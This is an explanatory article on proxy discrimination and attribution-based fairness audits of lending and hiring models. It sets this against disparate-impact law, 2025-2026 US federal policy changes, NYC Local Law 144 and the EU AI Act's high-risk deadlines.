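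Replacing every changed decision with its alternative raised women's selection rate from 8% of men's to 45%. By the study's figures, this would also cut the share of people who advance from 12.8% to about 6.6%, so much of the improvement must come from rejecting people who had advanced. The ratio is still below the 80% threshold that US regulators have traditionally used as a warning sign of disparate impact. Barach attributes the remaining difference to education, working hours and other features correlated with the protected attributes.

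### Senses of proxy discrimination

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, identifies seven relationships that writers combine in different ways to define "proxy discrimination". The table applies them to a model that uses postcode, with race as the protected attribute.

| Relationship | What it means | Can an attribution detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Postcode predicts race | No, this requires data on race and postcode |
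| Proxy use | Postcode influences the output | Yes, through postcode's own attribution |
| Target unused | Race does not influence the output | Yes, if the test covers enough inputs |
| Bottom-line impact | Outputs differ by race | No, this requires outcome rates |
| Consequential use | Using postcode produces that difference | Partly, by splitting the group gap among features |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses postcode because it predicts race | No |
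| Substitution | The model uses postcode because race is unavailable | Only by comparing models trained with and without race |

A cross-label gap for race is directly relevant to only one row, "target unused". An auditor looking for proxy use has to compute the suspected proxy's attribution, and even a large attribution does not show that the feature is acting as a proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test that predicts sickle cell anaemia. The gene is associated with race, but there is an obvious reason to use the test in a model that predicts the disease.

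To test whether a model uses a feature because the feature is linked with race, Tschantz suggests training models on several datasets, some with the link and some without. If only the models trained with the link use the feature, the link is probably the reason. But there is no standard way to remove the link from data, and the test does not show whether a person chose the algorithm in order to exploit the link.

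The test for substitution can also mislead. If two features are identical, ridge regression, which spreads weight over correlated inputs, gives each a weight of 0.5. If an auditor removes one, the other gets a weight of 1. The auditor could conclude that either feature is a proxy for the other, depending on which one they removed.

Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct and that a rule against every weak proxy would prohibit almost all classification. For legal purposes, the reason for using the proxy matters most. Tschantz cites the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who treat deliberate use of a proxy because of its link to a protected group as disparate treatment. If an algorithm picks up the proxy only because it improves accuracy, they treat that as disparate impact.

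### Disparate impact depends on outcomes and reasons

A claimant in a disparate impact case starts with outcome rates. The lender's score x, for example, doesn't use the protected attribute, but it approved 31% of one group and 69% of the other, a ratio of 0.45, well below 0.8. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Examples of Discrimination* (2025), a real lender, Upstart, used neither race nor proxies for it, but its model still approved Black applicants at lower rates.

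The lender or employer can then try to justify the practice. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that a company could call any feature that improves predictions a business necessity. An attribution cannot resolve that dispute, because it measures how much the model relies on a feature, not whether the feature is a good reason for the decision. It may help a claimant identify which feature produces the disparity, although each feature's share depends on the attribution method.

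### US federal policy in 2026

An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In credit, the CFPB declared in a 2026 rule that ECOA does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The rule also removed the "effects test" from the regulation, according to the agency's page on *12 CFR Part 1002*. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows such claims.

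The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, fair-housing groups and two analytics companies have challenged it in court but did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. Both sides are due to finish filing their arguments in January 2027. The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, still allows disparate-impact claims under a 2015 Supreme Court decision.

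In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an agency cannot remove it. But in June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the agency's interpretation of these provisions is unconstitutional. The opinion treats unequal outcomes as a way to uncover intentional discrimination, according to the Center for Workplace Compliance's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026). Under this reading, an employer only has to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that claimants would have to trace the disparity to a particular policy and show that another option would work just as well.

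The opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Workers can still sue, but they can expect less help from the EEOC, which has stopped investigating these cases, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, the source of the 80% benchmark. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

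State law provides a separate basis for discrimination claims. The National Consumer Law Center reports that the lender Earnest Operations paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle a case about an AI model that discriminated against Black, Latino and immigrant applicants.

The federal shift makes evidence of disparate treatment more important, including evidence against models that use race or sex to even out results. The Justice Department objects that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. If a developer adds the protected attribute to a score to equalize approval rates, as in x + A, the attribute will have a non-zero attribution, which people in the group that did not benefit could use as evidence.

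### Audit duties and the EU AI Act

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit must report selection rates and impact ratios. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also does not require attributions, so an auditor can calculate the required figures without examining how the model works.

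US credit law comes closer to requiring attributions. A lender that declines an applicant must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Lenders can use attributions to find those reasons, but Regulation B does not prescribe a method. It requires lenders to explain why they declined the applicant, not to show how sex or race affects each possible output.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, provide information about how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act also gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An attribution could help with several of these duties, but the Act does not require one.

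Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring and credit systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's existing bans on direct and indirect discrimination apply in the meantime, whether or not a decision involves AI.
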